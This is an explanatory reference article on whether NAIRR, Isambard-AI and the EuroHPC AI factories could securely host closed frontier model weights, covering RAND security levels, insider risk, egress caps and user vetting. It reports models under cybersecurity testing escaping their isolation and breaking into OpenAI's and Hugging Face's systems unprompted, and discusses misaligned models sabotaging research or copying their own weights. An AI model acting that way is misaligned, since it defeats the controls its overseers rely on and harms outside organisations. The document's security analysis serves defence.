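# Could national AI research computers hold closed frontier model weights? The security of NAIRR, Isambard-AI and the EuroHPC AI factories

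## What are national AI research computers, and why might closed model weights be placed on one?

A national AI research computer is a publicly funded supercomputer, or a pool of them, that researchers can use without buying the hardware. These machines exist because work on large AI models takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a few companies own most of the world's supply. The United States has the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), the United Kingdom has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), whose largest machine has been Isambard-AI in Bristol, and the European Union has the AI factories of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking.

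Researchers can bring their own models to these machines, or models that anyone can download. The most capable models of late 2026 are not available in either way, because developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Some research needs the weights themselves, and a public supercomputer is one place where a developer could put them.

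### The three programmes

NAIRR is a programme that connects researchers, teachers and students with machines, cloud credits, datasets and models owned by other organisations. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners have joined, according to NSF. Nvidia pledged $30 million, most of it in computing time on its own cloud, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in Azure credits. NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will coordinate the owners of the machines and build a common portal. Bruch reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams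 and educators in two and a half years. The pilot's total computing power changes with each contribution. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the initial resources were equivalent to about 5,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, many of them already busy with other work.

The British programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), runs on a few large machines at universities. The government funded the £225 million Isambard-AI, which the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing built with HPE and Nvidia and now runs. It served about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The second AIRR machine is Zenith at the University of Cambridge, which replaced the older Dawn, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' report of the launch. Academics, companies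 and public bodies can apply for access. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, places Isambard-AI 15th in the November 2026 ranking of the world's supercomputers, down from 11th a year earlier, and notes that the government pledged in 2025 to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. The University of Bristol describes every call for access as oversubscribed, so a deposited model would compete for GPUs with projects already waiting.

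In the European Union, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a legal and funding body for public supercomputing, oversees the "AI factories". Each consists of a supercomputer suited to AI and a staff that trains and advises its users. Lemke and Schneider (2025), in *The European Union's AI Factories*, counted 19 sites from Spain to Finland and Greece, at a cost of some €10 billion, including six that the European Commission added in October 2025. Consortia made up mostly of universities and research institutes run the sites, which vary greatly in size. Jupiter, in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, while MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona had 4,480 GPUs in its accelerated partition in late 2025. Colossus, a private machine owned by the AI company xAI, has 200,000 AI chips, according to Lemke and Schneider. Researchers, start-ups and smaller firms use the AI factories' computers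 for free, though EuroHPC JU asks them to report on their work afterwards (*FAQs*).

All three programmes can run large models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the gap in scale between Jupiter and Colossus does not by itself rule out depositing weights. The programmes' purpose is a bigger obstacle, because each aims to serve as many users as it can, and a depositor would want as few people as possible to have access to the weights.

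### How a research supercomputer works

The machines come from different makers but share a layout. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered SP 800-223, divides a research supercomputer into access, computing, storage and management zones, and an ordinary job uses all four.

Suppose a biologist wants to train a model on 64 GPUs. She connects over the internet to a login node, a server in the access zone, which is the only zone with a direct link to outside networks. She uploads her dataset through a data transfer node in the same zone. From the login node she submits a job, a script that specifies which program to run and how many GPUs it needs. The scheduler, a program in the management zone, queues the job and assigns it to compute nodes in the computing zone when enough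 are free. Each node is a separate server with its own processors and memory, but a fast network lets them work as one machine. The nodes read the dataset from a shared file system in the storage zone and write the results there for her to collect later.

Administrators use a separate network to install software on the nodes, manage accounts and collect logs. They reach it through an extra checkpoint, such as a gateway server or a private connection with a separate login. Ordinary users don't need access to it.

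This layout favours speed, which leads to some of its weak points. Jobs commonly run directly on the hardware (*bare metal*), whereas commercial clouds often use virtual machines to separate customers. Several unrelated groups also use one research machine at the same time (*multi-tenancy*). Technical controls keep them apart, but Guo and colleagues observe that the only boundary is often file permissions and the nodes' operating systems. Depending on how a site configures its system, someone who gains full administrator rights on one compute node may have them on every machine in the zones. Guo and colleagues also say that a site cannot effectively separate its storage from the administrators of the computer it serves. The developer whose weights are on the machine (the depositor) would therefore have to trust the staff of the organisation that runs it (the host), unless special hardware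 shut them out. A NIST sequel by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapts 60 standard security controls to supercomputers, partly to protect AI models.

A project on one of these computers receives an *allocation*, a grant of computing time that hosts usually count in GPU hours. The "fast lane" at the European AI factories offers up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously. Under *federated identity*, a researcher logs in with her university account, and the university vouches for her. This saves the host a great deal of paperwork, but makes it depend on how carefully other institutions check their people and guard their passwords. *Zero trust* is a design that checks every request for access and doesn't trust a user or device just because it is already inside the network. This limits what an intruder can do with one stolen login, but does much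 less to stop an approved user from misusing access that the project needs.

### Why stolen weights cannot be recovered

Model weights are stored as a set of files. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, takes up about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and is a small fraction of a file system that holds petabytes, where users move large datasets in and out every day.

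Anyone who copies the weight files can run the model, given enough GPUs. The original stays in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. When someone abuses a model over the internet, the developer can close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but these measures work only on machines the developer controls, so they cannot stop the use of a stolen copy. A thief can also train the copy further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Courts may punish the thief or award damages, but they cannot confirm that every copy is gone. A host could repair nearly any other failure on a research computer, such as a corrupted file system or a hijacked account, but it could not undo the theft of weights. This is why there is interest in grading hosts before they receive weights, as the research organisation RAND does with a scale that runs from amateur attackers to the most capable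 states.

### Three kinds of access to a model

Discussions of "researcher access" often run together arrangements that carry very different risks.

Open weights are the simplest kind to put on a public machine. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines them as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and distinguishes them from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. The host doesn't need to keep open weights secret, because anyone who stole a copy could have downloaded it for free.

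Researchers can also send queries to a closed model, which runs on machines its developer controls or rents, and receive only the answers. NAIRR has offered this since its pilot. On NSF's list of pledges, Anthropic promised access to Claude for ten researchers on climate projects, and OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Microsoft offered OpenAI's models through its own cloud. No company on the list pledged to deposit closed weights.

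Placing closed weights on a public machine would be a new step. The developer would store its secret weights on hardware that someone else runs, and approved researchers would use the model there without needing their own copy. The host could let the researchers' programs use the model while blocking access to the weight files, though how well a shared supercomputer can enforce that is a separate problem.

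Such a deposit would mainly let researchers study a model's internal computations. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Researchers study these to find out how the model reaches an answer or whether it represents information that does not appear in its output. Querying a model does not reveal its activations unless the developer chooses to expose them. Public machines already support this kind of research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that uses NAIRR resources and the DeltaAI cluster in Illinois to let US researchers explore the internal computations of large models.

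Access to weights also lets researchers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Safety researchers do this to measure how easily a model's safeguards can be removed and to look for abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Developers can offer fine-tuning through their own interfaces, but then they choose the methods, can see the data, and are likely to block experiments that test their safeguards.

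The third gain is reproducibility. A developer can change a model behind its interface, add new filters or retire it, so an outsider who repeats a test a year later may not be able to test the same system. With a fixed copy of the weights, another team can run the same test on the same model, though small differences in how GPUs round numbers may still change individual answers.

A developer could give outsiders all of this on its own systems. The argument for using a public machine is that the company whose model is being studied would not also select the projects, watch the experiments or control the computing time. This independence matters most for findings the company would rather not see. The biologist has little need for it because she can do her work with queries or a downloaded model.

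### How far open weights would do

If open models perform nearly as well as closed ones, most of this research can use them, with no secret weights to protect. By late 2026 the gap was small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

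Other measurements give a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found the top open model more than half a year behind on skills relevant to hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, reported a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. If developers of open models had tuned them to the public tests, that would explain the difference, and the lags measured on those tests would be too short. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

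Even a lag of eight or ten months is short compared with the time an academic project takes. A method for reading activations that works on Kimi K3.1 Pro has a fair chance of working on a closed model of similar ability, and anyone can check the result. Open weights look sufficient for developing methods and training researchers, so depositing closed weights for those purposes would add a security burden for little benefit.

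Experiments on open models cannot settle questions about a particular closed model, because two models with equal scores may differ in their training, safeguards and hidden faults. An experiment on Kimi will not show whether Claude Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it detects a test, or how much training it takes to remove that model's refusals. The gap between open and closed models also matters more for research on dangerous abilities, because these tend to appear first in closed models, and the cyber figures suggest that open models follow more slowly in that area. There is thus a research case for a deposit, but it covers only a modest number of projects, most of them on safety. A programme could support those projects without opening the weights to its thousands of users.

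If an open model matches a closed one within months, a stolen copy of the closed model soon loses much of its commercial value. A thief could do the most with it before then, while nobody else has its abilities, and that is also when depositing the weights for safety research would be most useful.

A programme asked to hold closed model weights could respond in four ways. It could put them on its current shared tier, which ordinary approved projects use side by side. It could strengthen that tier first. It could build a separate tier, with its own machines or partition and its own users, rules and operators. Or it could decline, leaving researchers with open weights, queries and whatever access developers grant on their own systems. The choice depends on what a developer would require of a host and on how the three programmes guard their machines. The programmes publish only some of their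 safeguards, so one that no public document mentions may still be in place.

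## What would a developer need from a host before handing over weights?

There seems to be no published standard for placing closed weights on a public research computer, so a developer would have to write its own terms. It would probably start from how it protects the weights on its own systems. The usual vocabulary for describing that protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for which RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

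### RAND's five security levels

RAND first sorted attackers into five classes by their money, staff, skill and existing access to the target, and assumed that each class had all the abilities of the one below. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each. The security levels SL1 to SL5 match the five classes, so a system reaches SL3 if it can probably stop attackers of the third class.

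| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated devices for weights, software interfaces that make copying harder, approval by more than one person |
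| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware caps on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

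For a public host, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. On a national research computer, thousands of approved users have working accounts. A dishonest user, or a thief with a stolen login, already has access that an outside attacker would first have to gain.

RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance, not as a certification standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They agreed much more about insiders, whom they generally saw as a significant danger.

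RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, and gives a less secure second copy of the weights as an example. Any deposit creates a second copy, and a thief will go for whichever copy is easier to reach. A developer therefore has good reason to ask a host for at least the protection its own systems provide.

### Standards and proposals since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started in 2025, works with security staff from AI companies and hopes to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

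Their main defence is the *weight enclave*, a section of an isolated network that sits in one building and holds the weights and every machine that needs direct access to them. Only software that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

Fine-tuning and studying a model's internal computations require direct access to the weights, so Thiergart and colleagues place both inside the enclave. They also forbid interactive coding there, which would seriously hinder the research that makes a deposit worthwhile. Someone who studies activations typically writes a few lines of code, looks at the result and writes a few more, but the draft would require each change to be tested and signed. A host could instead offer a fixed set of approved tools, but someone would have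 to decide which experiments the tools allow. If the depositor decided, researchers would lose some of the independence that a public machine should give them.

The draft is meant for AI companies that are close to automating their own research, and few academic projects would justify its full cost. But it shows which measures take years to prepare, including those for buildings and chips, so a programme that wants strong protection has to plan for it before buying a machine. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get American AI systems to that level.

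Existing data-centre certificates would give a developer only part of the assurance it needs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that, outside classified sites, current standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic leaks. It recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems, then recording where the networks that connect AI chips need extra protection.

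No general compliance regime fills the gap either. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It outlined four options for AI, ranging from standards enforced by government inspectors to voluntary cooperation, and found that regimes work less well when they lack capable leadership, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance or means of enforcement. The options are aimed at developers, so they might not cover a university that holds someone else's weights. The deposit contract would then have to set the requirements, checks and penalties.

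### What Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own weights

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists the company's security measures. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, keeps detailed logs and has the hosting sites inspected. Authorised staff reach the weights through interfaces with rate limits. Models run in sandboxes, closed software environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default. Outside auditors and testers check the controls. The list does not mention encrypting weights while chips are computing with them, but OpenAI calls it non-exhaustive, so the company may do that too.

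Anthropic ties its security to what a model can do. It introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard with Claude Opus 4, partly to make the weights harder to steal (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Under a non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, no employee has permanent high-level access to the weights. Someone who needs access states a reason, confirms the request on a hardware device and receives temporary permission once a colleague approves. Researchers' everyday tools give no direct access to the weights. The plan also includes decoy weights that would alert the security team if anyone accessed them.

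In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. RAND puts insiders in SL3, so Anthropic's standard covered a narrower group at that point. Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

A developer may tolerate some insider risk among its own staff because it hired them, can watch them and can dismiss them. It has no such control over a host's administrators, so it might reasonably ask for stricter limits on them than on its own employees.

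While preparing to test its model Astra, OpenAI promised to give outside testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier work. This is a small precedent for a developer setting terms for other people's machines. A public host could expect something similar, with stricter terms if it also stored the weights.

### Why a host must also contain the model

A model that can write and run programs may attack the computer it runs on. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how this happened during the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got past the controls that isolated them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

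Safety researchers on a public machine would often create the same conditions, because they remove safeguards to study them. The models are also becoming more dangerous to test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For models at that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release, so OpenAI could hardly deposit Astra with a host that had none. The exact rule may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

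How much this matters on a shared supercomputer depends on the experiment. A researcher can record a model's activations as it processes text without giving it tools or network access. Testing the model as an agent that can issue commands to reach a goal gives it some of what it would need for an attack. A cautious host could begin with activation studies and allow agents only in an environment built for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists sandboxed research environments among the company's own precautions.

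Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as an insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights to another machine. Many defences against foreign states would also work against a misaligned model, but the draft contains no measures designed specifically for one. A host would have to design some of this protection itself or get it from the depositor.

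### Eight requirements for a host

The following list is this reference's own synthesis of these sources. No developer or standards body has adopted it.

1. One accountable operator: a single organisation runs the machine and answers for it. If one body owns the hardware, another approves the users and a third handles security, the depositor needs to know which of them can shut the system down and who is liable when something goes wrong.

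2. Isolation from other users: the weights have their own storage, and the nodes that use them serve nobody else at the same time. RAND asks for dedicated devices from SL3 upwards. File permissions alone would not be enough.

3. Egress limits: the host caps how much data can leave in a given time. A hardware cap is safer than a software setting, which an intruder with administrator rights could change.

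4. Protection of weights in storage and in use: encryption makes a stolen disk useless to a thief who lacks the key. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights before they can compute with them, so protection at that stage takes confidential computing, hardware that can shut out even the machine's administrators.

5. Limits on administrators: no one person can read or copy the weights. The host requires two people for such operations, grants access for a particular task and keeps logs that the administrators cannot alter.

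6. Vetted users: the host knows who each researcher is and checks them in proportion to what they can reach. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about numbers. Some said weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people at most had access, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that restrictive interfaces can ease this conflict, because a user who can only run approved operations poses less danger than one who can open the files.

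7. Monitoring with prompt notice to the depositor: someone watches for unusual activity at all hours and tells the developer about a suspected theft before the host has finished its own investigation. Early notice might allow the developer to stop the copying partway. After a completed theft, it would at least have time to warn governments and the companies most exposed to the model's abilities.

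8. A contract covering liability, audit and deletion: the contract states who bears the cost of a loss, allows the depositor to test the controls and obliges the host to delete every copy at the end, including backups and fine-tuned versions. Since nobody can fully prove a deletion, the right to inspect the system while it is running is worth more than a certificate afterwards.

A host contains the model mainly through isolation, egress limits and monitoring, but it must apply these controls to the model's own actions as well as people's.

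A developer can use RAND's security levels to set how strong each of these protections should be. SL3 is a sensible minimum because it is the lowest level that covers insiders. SL4 is a better target for a developer's newest model, since foreign intelligence agencies have an obvious interest in stealing it. Requiring SL5 would rule out every host, and probably every developer too. A developer could accept SL3 for an older model whose abilities are already available in open models, though it would also be less useful for research.

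### How much protection an egress limit gives

The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. The example model here has one trillion parameters and takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The last column of the table covers the case where a thief first compresses the weights to half their size by storing each number less precisely, which usually leaves a working but somewhat worse model.

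| Outgoing speed | Full copy | Half-size copy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | about 13 minutes | about 7 minutes |
| 1 Mb/s | about 93 days | about 46 days |

Real transfers run slower because disks and network software rarely keep up with the full speed of a link. Even so, at 10 Gb/s a thief could finish before anyone had read the first alert. At 1 Mb/s the theft would take weeks or months. That would give a monitoring team many chances to notice it, but the cap is of little use if nobody watches the traffic.

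RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits of this kind. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely inconvenience legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm ordinary work. On a research host, which view is right would depend on what researchers need to take out. A cap of 1 Mb/s lets through about 125,000 characters of plain text per second, which is more than enough for reading a model's answers.

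Activations are much larger. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers for every *token* (a word or part of a word). One token then yields 2 megabytes of activations, which take 16 seconds to transfer at 1 Mb/s. A text of 1,000 tokens would take about four and a half hours, and the activations for 500,000 tokens would be as large as the weights themselves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need. Where it isn't, they call for other controls, and they suggest processing results inside the enclave so that less has to leave. Researchers on a capped host would have to analyse activations there and export only summaries.

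The cap must also apply to total outgoing traffic. If a host allowed 1 Mb/s per account, an attacker who controlled 100 accounts could take the full terabyte in about 22 hours. Someone who carries a portable drive out of the building avoids the network, and so does an administrator who restores a backup elsewhere. Only physical security and limits on administrators help against these thefts.

An attacker may not need the weights. They could instead train another model on the answers of the one they want to imitate, which RAND lists as a separate method called *distillation*. Those answers are text and pass easily under the cap. The ideas behind a model can be smaller still, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

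An egress limit does even less to contain a model that attacks other computers. A 10-kilobyte program takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 1 Mb/s. To prevent such attacks, the host has to control which machines the model can contact, or cut it off from outside networks.

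## How is NAIRR secured, and who may use it?

NAIRR's machines belong to the universities, government laboratories and companies that run them, and each provider is responsible for its own security. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that privacy and security capabilities are specific to each resource and may differ between providers. A developer would therefore have to assess a particular machine and the people who run it, rather than NAIRR as a whole.

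NAIRR's machines vary a great deal. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported sites with Nvidia H100 chips or the related Grace Hopper. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) had 608, the DeltaAI cluster in Illinois 456, San Diego 136, and Pittsburgh and Purdue 80 each. The list also includes Chameleon, a research cloud that runs jobs on bare metal, and a closed environment for the statistical analysis of confidential federal data, and one set of controls could hardly suit both. Companies contribute clouds too, but those of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause in January 2026.

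Even the smallest of the five H100 sites could probably run a closed frontier model. The one-terabyte example model would need about 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus a few more for working space.

### The Task Force's plan

Congress ordered a study of NAIRR in 2020, and a task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations finished it in January 2023. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing and data. Under its plan, a non-governmental "Operating Entity" would coordinate the programme, and partner organisations would supply the machines.

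The Operating Entity was to follow NIST's security guidelines and the Five Safes, a framework for controlling access to data. In the Task Force's version, reviewers approve each project and the individuals working on it. Users sign security agreements and complete training, and the operators monitor their access. A central platform manages the security settings. The operators guard the data against theft and attempts to identify the people in it. They also use technical limits and contracts to control what leaves the system.

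The Task Force wanted at least two zones, each with one set of security and access rules for all its machines. NAIRR-Open would serve ordinary research and teaching, where ease of use matters most. Its users would have one login that worked on every machine, and its operators would follow practices that academic computing had developed over two decades.

NAIRR-Secure would consist of one or more closed environments under a common set of controls. The Task Force designed it for health records and Controlled Unclassified Information, which is government information that is not secret but is still restricted by law. A specialised provider would run NAIRR-Secure, watch for attacks and check that projects complied with the controls.

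Some owners of sensitive data require an Authorization to Operate, a senior official's formal decision to accept the remaining risk of running a particular system. The NAIRR-Secure provider would have to obtain one whenever a data owner required it. This is the only point in the plan's security design where someone formally accepts a risk. The Task Force mentioned non-governmental data owners as well as federal agencies, so in principle a company could have asked for one before handing over its data.

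The Task Force did not design either zone for closed model weights. It asked for at least two zones, so a third for weights would fit the plan.

### What the pilot built instead

The pilot was smaller and looser than the Task Force's plan. NSF and its partners connected existing machines and services, and the providers kept their own rules. The biggest departure from the plan was to let security and access policies differ between providers in the open zone, where the Task Force wanted them to be uniform.

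The pilot did adopt the Task Force's governance outline. Agencies that contribute resources sit on a Steering Committee, which advises a Program Management Office staffed by federal officials. The office recruits partners and sets policies on participation, allocations and awards. The NAIRR Pilot lists three working groups below the office, for allocations, the web portal and user experience. None has security as its main task. This suggests that the pilot had no central team to compare one provider's controls with another's, though it shows little about the machines themselves, since the providers have their own security staff.

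NAIRR Secure remains one of the programme's four focus areas, under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy (DOE). NSF describes NAIRR Secure's work as exploring secure infrastructure for controlled-access data, which is less ambitious than the permanent zone the Task Force planned.

### How a project gets approved

Applicants for a research allocation submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers read in a monthly round. The reviewers assess whether the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the method is feasible and ready to start, whether the team has relevant experience, and whether the project needs the resources requested. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines. Dahan and colleagues say a decision takes up to three months, and setting up access takes another one to three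 weeks. Smaller "start-up" projects use one resource for up to three months, and staff review these requests within two weeks.

These criteria are scientific and practical, and reviewers do not score a project on the harm it could do or whether its members can be trusted. Applicants must still name everyone on the team, including students, and declare any restrictions on their code or data, such as export controls, trade secrets or medical privacy. This helps the committee pick a suitable machine. A facility that hosted closed weights would need a separate review of each experiment's risks, particularly for projects that remove a model's safeguards.

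An existing rule would help independent safety researchers by letting applicants who request only government-funded resources ask to keep their proposals hidden from non-government partners. If a developer placed its model on a university machine, a team looking for that model's faults could apply without the developer reading its plans first. The developer might well object and ask for a say over who uses its weights.

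Dahan and colleagues state that projects must also make their research products openly available. A fine-tuned model is arguably a research product, so a team that fine-tuned deposited weights would seem to have to release the result publicly. NSF would have to write an exception before any such project began.

### Who counts as a US-based user

Everyone on a NAIRR project must work through an eligible organisation that is physically in the United States, which generally excludes Americans at universities abroad. Universities, non-profits, public agencies and small firms with federal grants qualify, and other companies may. Most resources do not require US citizenship, so a Chinese or French doctoral student at an American university can take part.

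Many NAIRR machines also serve people who never applied to NAIRR. ACCESS, an older NSF programme, allocates time on NSF-funded supercomputers, including some in NAIRR. Its rules matter to a depositor even if no ACCESS project uses the weights, because they help determine who else has an account on the machine.

ACCESS project leads must be at US institutions, but they may add collaborators from abroad. These collaborators must not appear on certain US government lists: state sponsors of terrorism, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, and companies and institutions the government links to foreign militaries. Individual providers can set stricter limits. ACCESS tightened its rules in September 2025. The summary in its *Announcements* applied the US-affiliation requirement to all users, but the fuller notice, *Important update* (2025), applied it only to project leads, as the current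 policy does.

These lists mostly name countries and organisations. Checking affiliations against them can catch a collaborator who openly works for a blacklisted laboratory, but not one who hides the connection, or an ordinary graduate student whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened. The checks therefore offer very little protection against the insiders whom a host at RAND's SL3 should be able to stop.

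DOE's laboratories have stricter access rules. ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, contributes experimental AI hardware to NAIRR. A DOE order in Argonne's contract requires every foreign national to get authorisation before using the centre's computers. Applicants without a current authorisation must fill in a special form, and staff may ask for identity documents. So a foreign researcher could face a government check on one NAIRR machine and none on another. The check is also limited because it does not cover Americans.

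### How identity is checked

Suppose the biologist from the first section has an ACCESS project and wants to add a postdoctoral researcher. The researcher registers for an ACCESS account with his university email address, which must match the institution he gives. ACCESS does not allow Gmail or Yahoo addresses. He accepts the rules of use, which he must do again every 12 months. The biologist then adds him to the project.

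ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires the project lead to vet everyone she adds to the project and attest that each account belongs to the intended person. She must also ensure that none of them is subject to a research security ban by NSF or another federal agency, and remove people once they no longer need access. TACC likewise holds the project lead responsible for all users, and can cancel the whole allocation if one of them breaks its rules.

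This arrangement costs little to run and works well enough for ordinary science. The biologist probably knows her postdoc better than an administrator would, but she is not a trained investigator, she wants the work to start, and she may have no way to discover a false employment history. A university email address is even weaker evidence. The policy does refer to authenticator codes, which make a stolen password less useful on systems that require them.

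The published NAIRR and ACCESS rules mention no background check for ordinary users. Providers may run their own checks, and the closed environment for federal statistics may well require more checks than a bare-metal research cloud does. For a deposit, the existing process could serve as a first filter. The host would then have to vet the few dozen people who would have access to the model, as a company vets new staff for a sensitive post.

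It would also have to vet its own administrators. The rules for users do not apply to the people who run the machines, and NAIRR has published no common standard for vetting them. This gap matters more to a depositor than the rules on collaborators do, because administrators can often read files that no user can open.

### The Operations Center and its powers

NSF has now assigned the NAIRR Operations Center to set common requirements. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the center with TACC, under an award NSF announced on 1 September 2026. The pilot had been due to expire that January, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

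NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (NSF 25-546, 2025), requires the Operations Center to establish "appropriate security requirements for users, partners, and resources" while upholding openness and transparency in research. NSF asked for leaders with experience in both cybersecurity and research security (protecting research from foreign interference and theft), and for safeguards and access controls for the new web portal.

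However, NSF will not pay the Operations Center to buy or run the machines that researchers use, or to hold the competitions that choose and fund them. The center can write a requirement, but other organizations must carry it out and pay for it. The call does not specify what would happen to a provider that failed to meet one. The center could perhaps refuse to offer that provider's machine through its portal, but NAIRR depends on donated and borrowed resources, and a strict rule might drive some providers away.

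Money is another limit. NSF's award to the Operations Center is about $7 million a year. The NAIRR Task Force had expected its Operating Entity to need $55–65 million a year, though for a much larger programme with several advisory boards. The Operations Center also has to build the portal, train users, promote the service and deal with dozens of partners. It could write a good security policy on that budget, but it seems unlikely to be able to inspect every provider regularly.

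The call sets out a series of deadlines. None of them mentions security policy by name, though several could settle part of it.

| Time after the award | What is due | How it could affect security |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A project execution plan, with plans for operations, partners, communications and the portal | The operations plan is the first natural place for requirements on users, partners and machines |
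| 6 months | A plan for measuring performance | It could track incidents or compliance, though NSF's examples concern usage and scientific results |
| 12 months | The new portal, and a plan for taking over allocations and user support | The portal will need its own access controls, and the plan could change how applicants are vetted |
| 24 months | The end of the handover from the pilot, and a performance review | NSF and the center will agree on new milestones, which could include a security standard |

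The three-month plan was due at the beginning of December 2026, counting from the announcement. The center submits it to NSF, and the call requires neither to publish it, so outsiders may not immediately learn whether it covers security. The 12-month plan, due around September 2027, matters most for vetting users. Until then, the separate teams from the pilot continue to handle allocations. A developer that wants to see a settled policy for all of NAIRR might have to wait until the 2028 review.

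Bruch names five leaders of the Operations Center, whose titles cover management, user services, computing interfaces and research infrastructure. None of the titles mentions security, and neither does the announcement's list of the center's functions. Press releases leave out a lot, and the duty in NSF's call still stands, but the omission fits a programme whose main purpose is to bring in more users.

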